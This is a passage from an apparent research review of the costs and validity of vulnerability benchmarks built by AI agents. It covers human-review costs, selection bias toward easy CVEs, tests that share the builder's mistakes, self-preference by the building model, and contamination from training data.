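The experiment ended at the seventh run, so it cannot rule out occasional successes after that. Ullah and colleagues had also used the same 60 CVEs to choose the models and write the instructions, so the success rate on a new set might level off at a different point. Since the main run stopped after three attempts, 51 percent is probably somewhat below what CVE-Genie could have reached with seven.

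Retrying failed CVEs soon becomes an expensive way to get more tasks. At up to $4 per failed attempt, four more runs on all 413 failures would cost up to about $6,600†. If those runs recovered 40 CVEs, each would cost up to about $165, far more than a success usually costs. Trying new CVEs is therefore better if the only goal is more tasks, but always doing so fills the benchmark with flaws that are easy to reproduce. Repeated runs make more sense for rare types of flaw or software.

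Each run is also another chance for the pipeline to accept a false reproduction. If the critics wrongly accept a mock of an impossible-to-reproduce CVE in 2 percent of runs, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance after seven runs is 13 percent. The audit of CVE-Genie found no false reproductions among 50 successes after three runs, so this was not a serious problem there. It could be a problem for a pipeline with less strict critics, and tasks that succeed only after many runs deserve closer review.

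### Cost per attempt and cost per task

Published costs are usually given per attempt, so they look lower than the cost of a finished task. The last column below gives the cost per successful or valid task.

| Pipeline | Published figure | Including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | $0.87 per instance | $3.91 per task† |
| CVE-Genie | $2.77 per CVE | At least $5.44, and probably about $11 or more, per reproduced CVE† |
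| CVE-Factory | 48 minutes per reproduction | 85 minutes per valid task† |
| SEC-bench Pro | None | Unknown |

Lee and colleagues describe SEC-bench's $0.87 cost as "per instance" in one place and "per verification" in another, which could mean per attempt or per finished task. Their costs for individual projects suggest it is per attempt, because weighting each project's average cost by its number of attempts gives $0.87, while weighting by finished tasks gives $0.81†. At $0.87 each, the 898 attempts cost about $780 in total, or $3.91 for each of the 200 finished tasks.

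The cost per task varies far more between projects than the cost per attempt does. An attempt on the PHP interpreter cost $1.17 and one on mruby $0.61. With failed attempts included, each PHP task cost $28 and each mruby task about $1†.

SEC-bench's full system cost slightly more per attempt than its single agent, but less per finished task once failures are counted ($3.15 compared with $5.14†), because it succeeded nearly twice as often. With only 13 successes for the full system and 7 for the single agent, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

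For CVE-Genie, dividing the average cost of $2.77 by the 51 percent yield gives $5.44 per reproduced CVE. This is correct only if the $2.77 covers all three runs, which seems unlikely. About 158 CVEs reached the spending limit in all three runs. If the $5 limit applied to each run, these CVEs alone cost about $2,370 (158 × 3 × $5), which is more than the total of $2,330 for all 841 CVEs at an average of $2.77.

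The $2.77 is therefore more likely to be the average for a single run. The 413 failures took three runs each and the 428 successes took at least one each, so there were at least 1,667 runs. At $2.77 each, they would cost about $4,600, or nearly $11 per reproduced CVE†.

Luo and colleagues report that CVE-Factory takes an average of 48 minutes per reproduction. They compare this with the 5 to 24 hours that experts spent on each CVE-Bench task and conclude that CVE-Factory is 6 to 30 times faster. They show the costs of its agents only as distributions in a chart.

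The comparison leaves out the rejected tasks and the time people spent on reviews. If the 554 CVEs also took 48 minutes each, CVE-Factory needed 85 minutes of running time per valid task. The experts also did different work, setting up web applications and writing exploits, while CVE-Factory produces repair tasks with tests and a reference fix.

Luo and colleagues report that 20 copies of the pipeline working in parallel rebuilt all 215 PatchEval tasks in under five hours. This does not fit the paper's figure of 48 minutes per task, at which the work would have taken 8.6 hours†. Finishing in five hours requires an average of at most 28 minutes per task. At either speed, many copies of the pipeline running at once can build hundreds of tasks in a day, which no small team of experts could do.

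### A formula that includes human review

A more complete estimate has to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking results:

`cost per valid task = (a + p × r) ÷ (p × v)`

Here, *a* is the average cost of running the agents on one CVE, including repeated runs. *p* is the share of CVEs that the pipeline reports as successful, *v* is the share of those reported successes that pass human review, and *r* is the cost of reviewing one reported success.

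CVE-Factory's results give *p* = 499 ÷ 554, or 0.90, and *v* = 312 ÷ 499, or 0.625. The other two values have to be assumptions. Suppose the agents cost $10 per CVE to run and a review takes an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, so *r* is $50. Half an hour is within the 20 to 45 minutes that LSCBench's experts needed to review a specification.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 554 × $10 | $5,540 |
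| Human review | 499 × $50 | $24,950 |
| Total | | $30,490 |
| **Cost per valid task** | $30,490 ÷ 312 | **About $98** |

On these assumptions, review makes up 82 percent of the cost. Halving agent costs would save only $9 per valid task. If 90 percent of reported successes passed review, the cost per valid task would fall by about $30, to $68. More expensive agents or additional automatic checks would therefore be worth the money if they prevented enough mocks and static tests.

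At the same hourly rate, the 5 to 24 hours of expert work on a CVE-Bench task would cost $500 to $2,400. Agents would still be much cheaper if an expert reviewed every result, but the saving would be far smaller than if we counted only the cost of running the agents.

Reviewing only a sample reduces the cost further. Checking 50 of CVE-Genie's 428 successes at $50 each would add less than $6 per task, averaged over all 428. This is reasonable when the sample contains no errors. A sample of CVE-Factory's tasks would have shown that more than a third were faulty, but someone would still have had to review the rest to find the faulty ones.

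About one in four of CVE-Genie's rejected attempts had a correct exploit, so a person would have to review about four of them to find one, which would cost roughly $200. Reproducing a different CVE would usually cost less.

The formula leaves out the cost of developing the pipeline, such as the trials Ullah and colleagues ran to choose their models. None of the teams reports a total development cost. If development cost $20,000, it would add $64 to each of 312 tasks but only $20 to each of 1,000. For a benchmark of a few dozen CVEs, building the tasks by hand could therefore be cheaper than developing a new pipeline.

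## Testing agents on tasks that agents built

A task can be hard for an agent even if a similar agent reproduced the CVE while building it. SEC-bench's pipeline had reproduced all 200 flaws in the benchmark, but the best agent that Lee and colleagues tested in 2025 triggered only 18 percent of them and patched 34 percent. Claude models built the tasks in LiveCVEBench, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved at most 42 percent of them.

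The main reason is that construction agents have far more information.

| Benchmark | What construction agents have | What tested agents get |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench, PoC task | The full bug report, sometimes with a PoC, and the developers' candidate fixes | A description, the sanitizer's report and the code |
| SEC-bench Pro | A working PoC, the fix and the bug report | The source files to examine, the type of flaw and the type of error |
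| LiveCVEBench | The CVE record, its links and web search | A user's complaint and the vulnerable software |

Construction agents can also fail without harming the benchmark, whereas every failure by a tested agent lowers its score. SEC-bench's construction agents failed on 698 of 898 CVEs, and none of those CVEs became tasks.

The scores below come from the benchmarks' own papers. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested, so current agents would very likely score higher.

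| Benchmark | Agent and model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench, PoC | OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.0% |
| SEC-bench, patch | OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% |
| LiveCVEBench | Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.3% |
| | Terminus-2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1% |
| | Terminus-2, MiniMax M2 | 30.2% |
| | Terminus-2, Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% |
| | Terminus-2, GPT-5.1-Codex | 21.2% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% |
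| | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% |
| | OpenCode, GLM-5 | 3.8% |

In SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 used up its 90 minutes on 208 of the 344 tasks, so its score partly reflects speed.

The extra information explains how agents can build tasks they cannot solve, but four other problems remain. Some CVEs never become tasks, a construction agent can write its own mistakes into the tests, a model may do better on tasks it built, and developers can train and test a model on tasks from the same pipeline.

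### CVEs that never become tasks

Suppose a pipeline attempts 1,000 CVEs and succeeds much more often with easy ones. The numbers here are invented.

| Difficulty | CVEs | Tasks built | Agent's success rate | Solved, out of all CVEs | Solved, out of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 360 (90%) | 80% | 320 | 288 |
| Medium | 400 | 200 (50%) | 40% | 160 | 80 |
| Hard | 200 | 10 (5%) | 10% | 20 | 1 |
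| Total | 1,000 | 570 | | 500 (50%) | 369 (65%) |

The benchmark overstates this agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. It also understates improvement on hard CVEs. If a new version of the agent solves 60 percent of the hard CVEs, its success rate on all CVEs rises from 50 to 60 percent, but its benchmark score rises by only about 1 point.

The benchmark can even rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent that solves 75 percent of the easy CVEs, 35 percent of the medium ones and 60 percent of the hard ones would solve 56 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for the original agent. But it would score lower on the benchmark, with 61 percent to the original agent's 65.

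Researchers could correct for this by weighting each difficulty group by its share of the original CVEs, unless a group produced no tasks. The result would be imprecise, because ten hard tasks give a 95 percent margin of error of about 30 points on the hard group, or 6 points on the total. Researchers would also have to publish the CVEs that failed and rate their difficulty without relying on whether the agents had succeeded.

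The bias depends on whether the CVEs that are hard to build are also hard to solve, and the evidence from LiveCVEBench is mixed. JavaScript had CVE-Factory's highest construction success rate and was also the easiest of the four most common languages for tested agents to repair. But CVE-Factory built valid tasks for more than 75 percent of access-control flaws, and tested agents repaired only 27 percent of those in the benchmark. SQL injection flaws were harder to build, with at most about 62 percent becoming valid tasks, but easier to repair, with agents fixing 38 percent or more. Such a mismatch makes sense for repair tasks, because a program that is hard to install can still have a flaw that takes one line to fix.

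The link is probably closer for PoC tasks, because the construction agent and the tested agent both have to trigger the flaw. For example, SEC-bench has only two tasks from the PHP interpreter, so an agent that is unusually good at complex interpreters has little chance to show it.

### When a test repeats the builder's mistake

A construction agent that misunderstands a vulnerability can build the error into both the reference fix and the test. For the Creta plugin, it might write a fix that only deletes every "../" from the `layout` value and a test that only sends "../". The test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, so the automatic checks find nothing wrong. But an attacker can send "....//", which becomes "../" once the program deletes the "../" in the middle.

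A tested agent with the same misunderstanding as the builder would pass. Rejecting every suspicious value with an error page would be safer, but an agent that did this could fail if the tests expect the normal page. The benchmark would then reward agents for making the same assumptions as the builder.

Some evidence for shared mistakes comes from programming contests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three open models write tests for contest problems and then solve the same problems. The solutions passed the models' own tests much more easily than the contests' official tests. The researchers also took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with partly model-generated tests, and submitted them to the practice site LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20 percent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 percent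 of those to hard ones.

The LeetCode result shows that the tests were incomplete, which is not the same as a shared mistake. Ma and colleagues also found that model-written tests missed more faults in human code than in model code. That is bad for a benchmark meant to catch all kinds of faults, but it suggests the tests are fairly good at catching typical model mistakes. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the problems concerned security.

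Adding more tests from the same source helps less than one might expect, because they tend to catch the same faults. Ma and colleagues use this approximation:

`effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

Here, *n* is the number of tests and ρ is the average correlation between the faults they catch. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 tests are equivalent to about 4 independent ones, and adding more tests can never raise that number above 5. If each test has a 30 percent chance of catching a fault, 20 tests catch it 77 percent of the time, and thousands would catch it at most 83 percent of the time. Adding tests from a second author with different habits can therefore help more than adding many more from the first.

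In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write new tests for the 28 web applications in BaxBench, whose original tests came from security experts. They then ran both sets of tests on the same solutions. GPT-5's tests flagged more than twice as many solutions as insecure as the experts' tests did, and a manual review found only 1 of GPT-5's 71 exploits unsound. But among 2,227 working solutions, GPT-5's tests missed 164 that the experts' tests had flagged, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

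The problem was a test that GPT-5 had not written, and the researchers noticed it only when they compared GPT-5's work with somebody else's. Reviewing GPT-5's exploits one at a time would not have revealed it, because most of them were fine.

The same problem returns when the model that built the tasks also reviews the results. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026; a different group from CVE-Factory's) used GPT-5.6-Luna to write whole programs, plant flaws in them, and write the fixes and tests. The same model then reviewed one submitted patch per task, rating it twice, independently, from 0 to 100. If the two ratings differed by more than 20 points, the patch went to an expert. Experts judged 8 of 100 patches that had passed the tests to be incomplete. The true number is probably higher, because only 41 patches appear to have reached an expert, and the model that wrote the tests can easily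 make the same mistake in both ratings.

### Does a model do better on tasks it built?

Claude models built the tasks in LiveCVEBench, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lead it. They may lead simply because they were among the strongest coding models of 2025. PatchEval is a rough check on this because experts built its tasks. The scores below all come from runs with the same agent software, Mini-SWE-Agent.

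| Model | LiveCVEBench (built by Claude) | PatchEval (built by experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.4% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.6% | 19.3% |

If Claude models had a large advantage on tasks that Claude built, their lead over other models should shrink on PatchEval, which experts built. Opus 4.5 scores 1.66 times as high as MiniMax M2 on both benchmarks, but its lead over Qwen3-Coder-480B shrinks from 2.1 times on the Claude-built tasks to 1.66 times on PatchEval. The older Sonnet 4 trails MiniMax M2 on the Claude-built tasks and beats it on PatchEval. These results show no clear advantage, but the benchmarks also differ in languages and in the age of their CVEs, which could hide a modest one.

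The choice of agent software made a bigger difference than any of this. Opus 4.5 scored 27.8 percent with Claude Code, which also runs CVE-Factory's construction agents, and 42.3 percent with Terminus-2. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude Code's instructions, which do not tell the agent to run tests before it finishes.

Qwen3.8-Max helped write LSCBench's tests and specifications, and it placed in the middle of six models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* takes this as a sign that building the tasks gave the model no advantage, but its rank can't show whether it had one, because it might have placed last on tasks another model built. The same applies to *SecProbe*, where GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the model that built the tasks, came second to GLM-5.3.

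*Play Favorites* (2025) describes the opposite error in studies of models that grade answers. A model that gives its own answers the highest grades may be biased, or its answers may really be the best. Researchers need a separate measure of quality to tell which.

To separate a model's strength from an advantage on its own tasks, several models have to build benchmarks and then take all of them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, did this for translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The measure of bias compares a model's rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other two:

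`bias = own rank − average rank from the other models`

A rank of 1 is best, so a negative number means a model favoured itself. All three ranked themselves first. The researchers then repeated the comparison with an independent program as the grader, so that only the choice of texts could favour a model.

| Model | Wrote the texts and graded | Only wrote the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.26 | −0.12 |
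| GPT-4.1 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.55 | −0.09 |

A neutral grader removed most of Claude's bias but little of GPT-4.1's. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the texts each model wrote. In languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, these texts were repetitive, reflected the model's own style, and were easier for that model to translate.

CVE tasks should be less prone to this because the software comes from real projects, models have seen a lot of code, and running a program is a more neutral test than asking for a model's opinion. But in CVE-Factory the construction agents write both the bug report and the tests, so each task still reflects some of the model's style and judgement.

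The closest experiment in security is again from von Arx and colleagues. They built 40 web-application tasks with one set of models and 40 more with a completely different set. In the first set, GPT-5 managed the work and wrote the tests. They tested models from each set, plus models from neither as a control. The two benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.9, and the researchers saw no systematic advantage for the models that had built the tasks.

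This is good evidence against a large bias but weaker evidence against a small one, because the tested models ranged so widely in ability that an advantage of a few points would hardly change their order. The first set also mixed models from four developers, which could dilute any advantage for one of them. These tasks involve writing a new application, so the result may not apply to pipelines that reproduce CVEs.

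### Training and testing on one pipeline's tasks

Qwen3-32B's LiveCVEBench score rose from 5.3 to 35.8 percent after training on other CVE-Factory tasks. None of the training CVEs were in the benchmark, but the same pipeline built both sets, and the model trained on recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 at work. It could have learned to repair vulnerabilities or just what CVE-Factory's tasks are usually like.

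Luo and colleagues also tested the model on PatchEval and on Terminal-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of recordings from SETA, a collection of 400 terminal tasks.

| Model | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Trained on 4,000 SETA recordings | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
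| Trained on 4,000 CVE-Factory recordings | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.4% | 28.8% | 45.0% |

The improvement on PatchEval, which experts built, suggests that much of the gain is real skill. CVE-Factory training led to scores 1.65 times as high as SETA training did on LiveCVEBench, and 1.61 times as high on PatchEval. If the model had mainly learned patterns specific to one pipeline, the gain should have been much smaller on PatchEval.

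SETA training also produced more than half of the gain on LiveCVEBench, which suggests that the model learned a lot about working as an agent in general. Training on CVE-Factory tasks raised its average number of steps from 16 to 58, and it began testing its fixes instead of submitting them untested.

The trained model beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.4 points on the pipeline's own benchmark, but it trails by 5 points on PatchEval and by 16 on Terminal-Bench. One would expect these results if some of the training helps only with CVE-Factory's tasks.

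Neither outside benchmark is fully independent of the training. CVE-Factory packages follow Terminal-Bench's format, and 770 of the training CVEs came from PatchEval's training set. The paper's abstract also combines results from two models. The model trained on 4,000 recordings scored the 35.8 percent on LiveCVEBench, and one trained on 3,000 scored the 31.3 percent on Terminal-Bench. The two models differ by only two tasks on Terminal-Bench.

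Learning the format could affect scores even if no task repeats. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a model can score higher just from knowing how a certain kind of benchmark works. A model trained on CVE-Factory's tasks might learn that every complaint describes exactly one flaw and that a small edit near the named function is usually enough to fix it. Testing the trained model on tasks with an unknown number of flaws and no hint of their location would show how much it relies on these patterns.

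### Familiarity with public CVEs

Agents may also score well by recalling training data. The patch for a public CVE is usually online, often with an explanation, and a model may have been trained on it. Tasks built by people would have the same problem.

Luo and colleagues divided the LiveCVEBench results by whether each CVE appeared before or after the tested model's release. Every model did worse on the later CVEs except Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Terminus-2. They think models remember the projects more than the exact patches. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on earlier CVEs and 10.3 on later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 on one earlier CVE, but on a later one it explored for 34 steps and ran out of time.

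Other explanations are possible. The earlier and later groups contain different CVEs, and the later ones may be harder. The release date is also a poor dividing line, because a model's training data ends months before its release, so some of the "earlier" CVEs were new to it as well. For models released near the end of 2025, few later CVEs were left to test.

A better analysis would compare different models on the same CVEs, so that they face tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose one model's training ended before a group of CVEs appeared and another's ended afterwards. If the second model's lead is larger on those CVEs than on ones that neither model could have seen, familiarity is the likely reason.

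Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in SEC-bench results between flaws from before and after the end of the models' training (p = 0.27). But the test could have missed a large effect because it used only 15 flaws from each period. It also used only two old models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o wrote one working PoC for the earlier flaws and none for the later ones.

### Fresh, synthetic and private tasks

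The simplest remedy is to keep adding new CVEs, as LiveCVEBench does. Pipelines in which agents build the tasks are well suited to this, because people could not build tasks fast enough. But adding tasks makes scores hard to compare over time, since a change may come from the agents or from the tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks, for long-term comparison, with a live set drawn from recent disclosures.

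Another approach is to generate tasks on demand. *SecProbe* decides which ones to build with item response theory, a method from school and university testing:

`chance of success = σ(α × (θ − β))`

Here, θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, α is how sharply the task separates weak agents from strong ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If α is 1 and ability is 2 units higher than difficulty, the chance is 88 percent. A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the outcome is uncertain, so SecProbe looks for ability levels with few informative tasks and builds more tasks for those levels. It reached its target precision with 244 tasks, compared with 328 when it built tasks at random.

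A model cannot remember the fix for a program written after its training ended. But the generated programs are less realistic, and the tasks depend more on one model. SecProbe's programs have a median of about 1,000 lines, while the projects in SEC-bench average 482,000. CVE tasks are also partly protected from a builder's misunderstandings because other people supply the software, the flaw and usually the patch, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna writes all three in SecProbe. Still, experts rated a sample of SecProbe's tasks highly and would have accepted 92 percent of them for a benchmark.

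*CWE-bench*, by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), contains 250 tasks. For each one, the researchers insert new vulnerabilities into an open-source project with a known CVE and check that the published fix for that CVE does not pass. The agent receives the code and a description of possible threats, but no hint about the type, location or number of flaws. The researchers released 100 of the tasks and keep the other 150 private.

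Each model made four attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1 percent of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder all scored between 64 and 67 percent. Scores on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 points per model, and which set had the higher score varied by model. None of the tasks had been published when these models were trained, so the gap reflects only chance differences between the two sets. If future models do consistently better on the public tasks, they have probably learned something from them.

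Keeping tasks private also prevents outside researchers from inspecting them for the kinds of defects that experts found in CVE-Factory's tests. Publishing 100 tasks from the same process, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

LSCBench has a different source of unfamiliar code. Of its 150 scenarios, 35 come from companies' internal Java applications, which models have probably never seen. But comparing scores on these scenarios with scores on the public CVEs would not isolate the effect of familiarity, because the public CVEs are in other languages.

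A model can look strong on one benchmark and weak on another. GLM-5.3 came first of nine models in *SecProbe* and last of eleven in CWE-bench. These rankings don't directly contradict each other, because most of the other models in CWE-bench were different or newer.

### An experiment with several builders

A small version of the missing experiment would need hardly any new tasks. CVE-Factory has already rebuilt 215 flaws from PatchEval, so each has an expert-built version and a Claude-built one. Researchers could run Claude, GPT and Gemini agents on both. If Claude's lead is larger on the Claude-built versions, the difference can't come from the flaws, which are the same in both.

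A larger experiment would have models from several developers build tasks from the same list of recent CVEs, using the same pipeline, instructions and budget. Each model would then attempt the tasks from every builder, for CVEs that all of them had managed to reproduce. With two models, the results might look like this:

| | Tasks built by A | Tasks built by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 44% |
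| Model B | 40% | 42% |

Model A leads by 10 points on its own tasks and by 2 on B's. Half the difference between these leads, 4 points, is the average advantage that each model has on its own tasks:

`home advantage = (A's lead on A's tasks − A's lead on B's tasks) ÷ 2`

A's greater overall strength does not affect this number, because it adds the same amount to both leads. The number also stays the same if one builder's tasks are harder for every agent.

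The experiment would have to be large. With 200 tasks from each builder and one attempt per task, the margin of error would be about 7 points in either direction if the four scores were independent, which is too wide to detect an advantage of 4 points. With 1,000 tasks from each builder, it would be about 3 points. Using the same CVEs for every builder and allowing several attempts per task should narrow it further. Repeated runs are necessary in any case, because when Lee and colleagues ran the same agent five times on 80 SEC-bench patching tasks, its scores had a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

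Researchers could also use the saved patches to find shared mistakes by running every patch against the tests from each builder and from experts, without rerunning the agents. If A's tests often accept patches from A that the experts' tests reject, but rarely accept such patches from B, then A's tests probably contain the same mistakes as A's patches. All builders would first have to use the same environment and the same way of reaching the program, so that tests from one builder can run on patches made for another's tasks.

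To measure the effect of selection, experts could build tasks from a random sample of the CVEs that the pipelines failed to reproduce. If tested agents do about as well on these as on the rest of the benchmark, leaving those CVEs out has little effect on the scores. If they do much worse, the benchmark overstates what agents can do, and the sample would give a rough estimate of how much.

The same design extends to training. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on A's tasks and another on B's, then test both copies on new tasks from each builder. Skill at repairing vulnerabilities should help with both sets, while habits learned from one builder's tasks should help mainly with new tasks from that builder.
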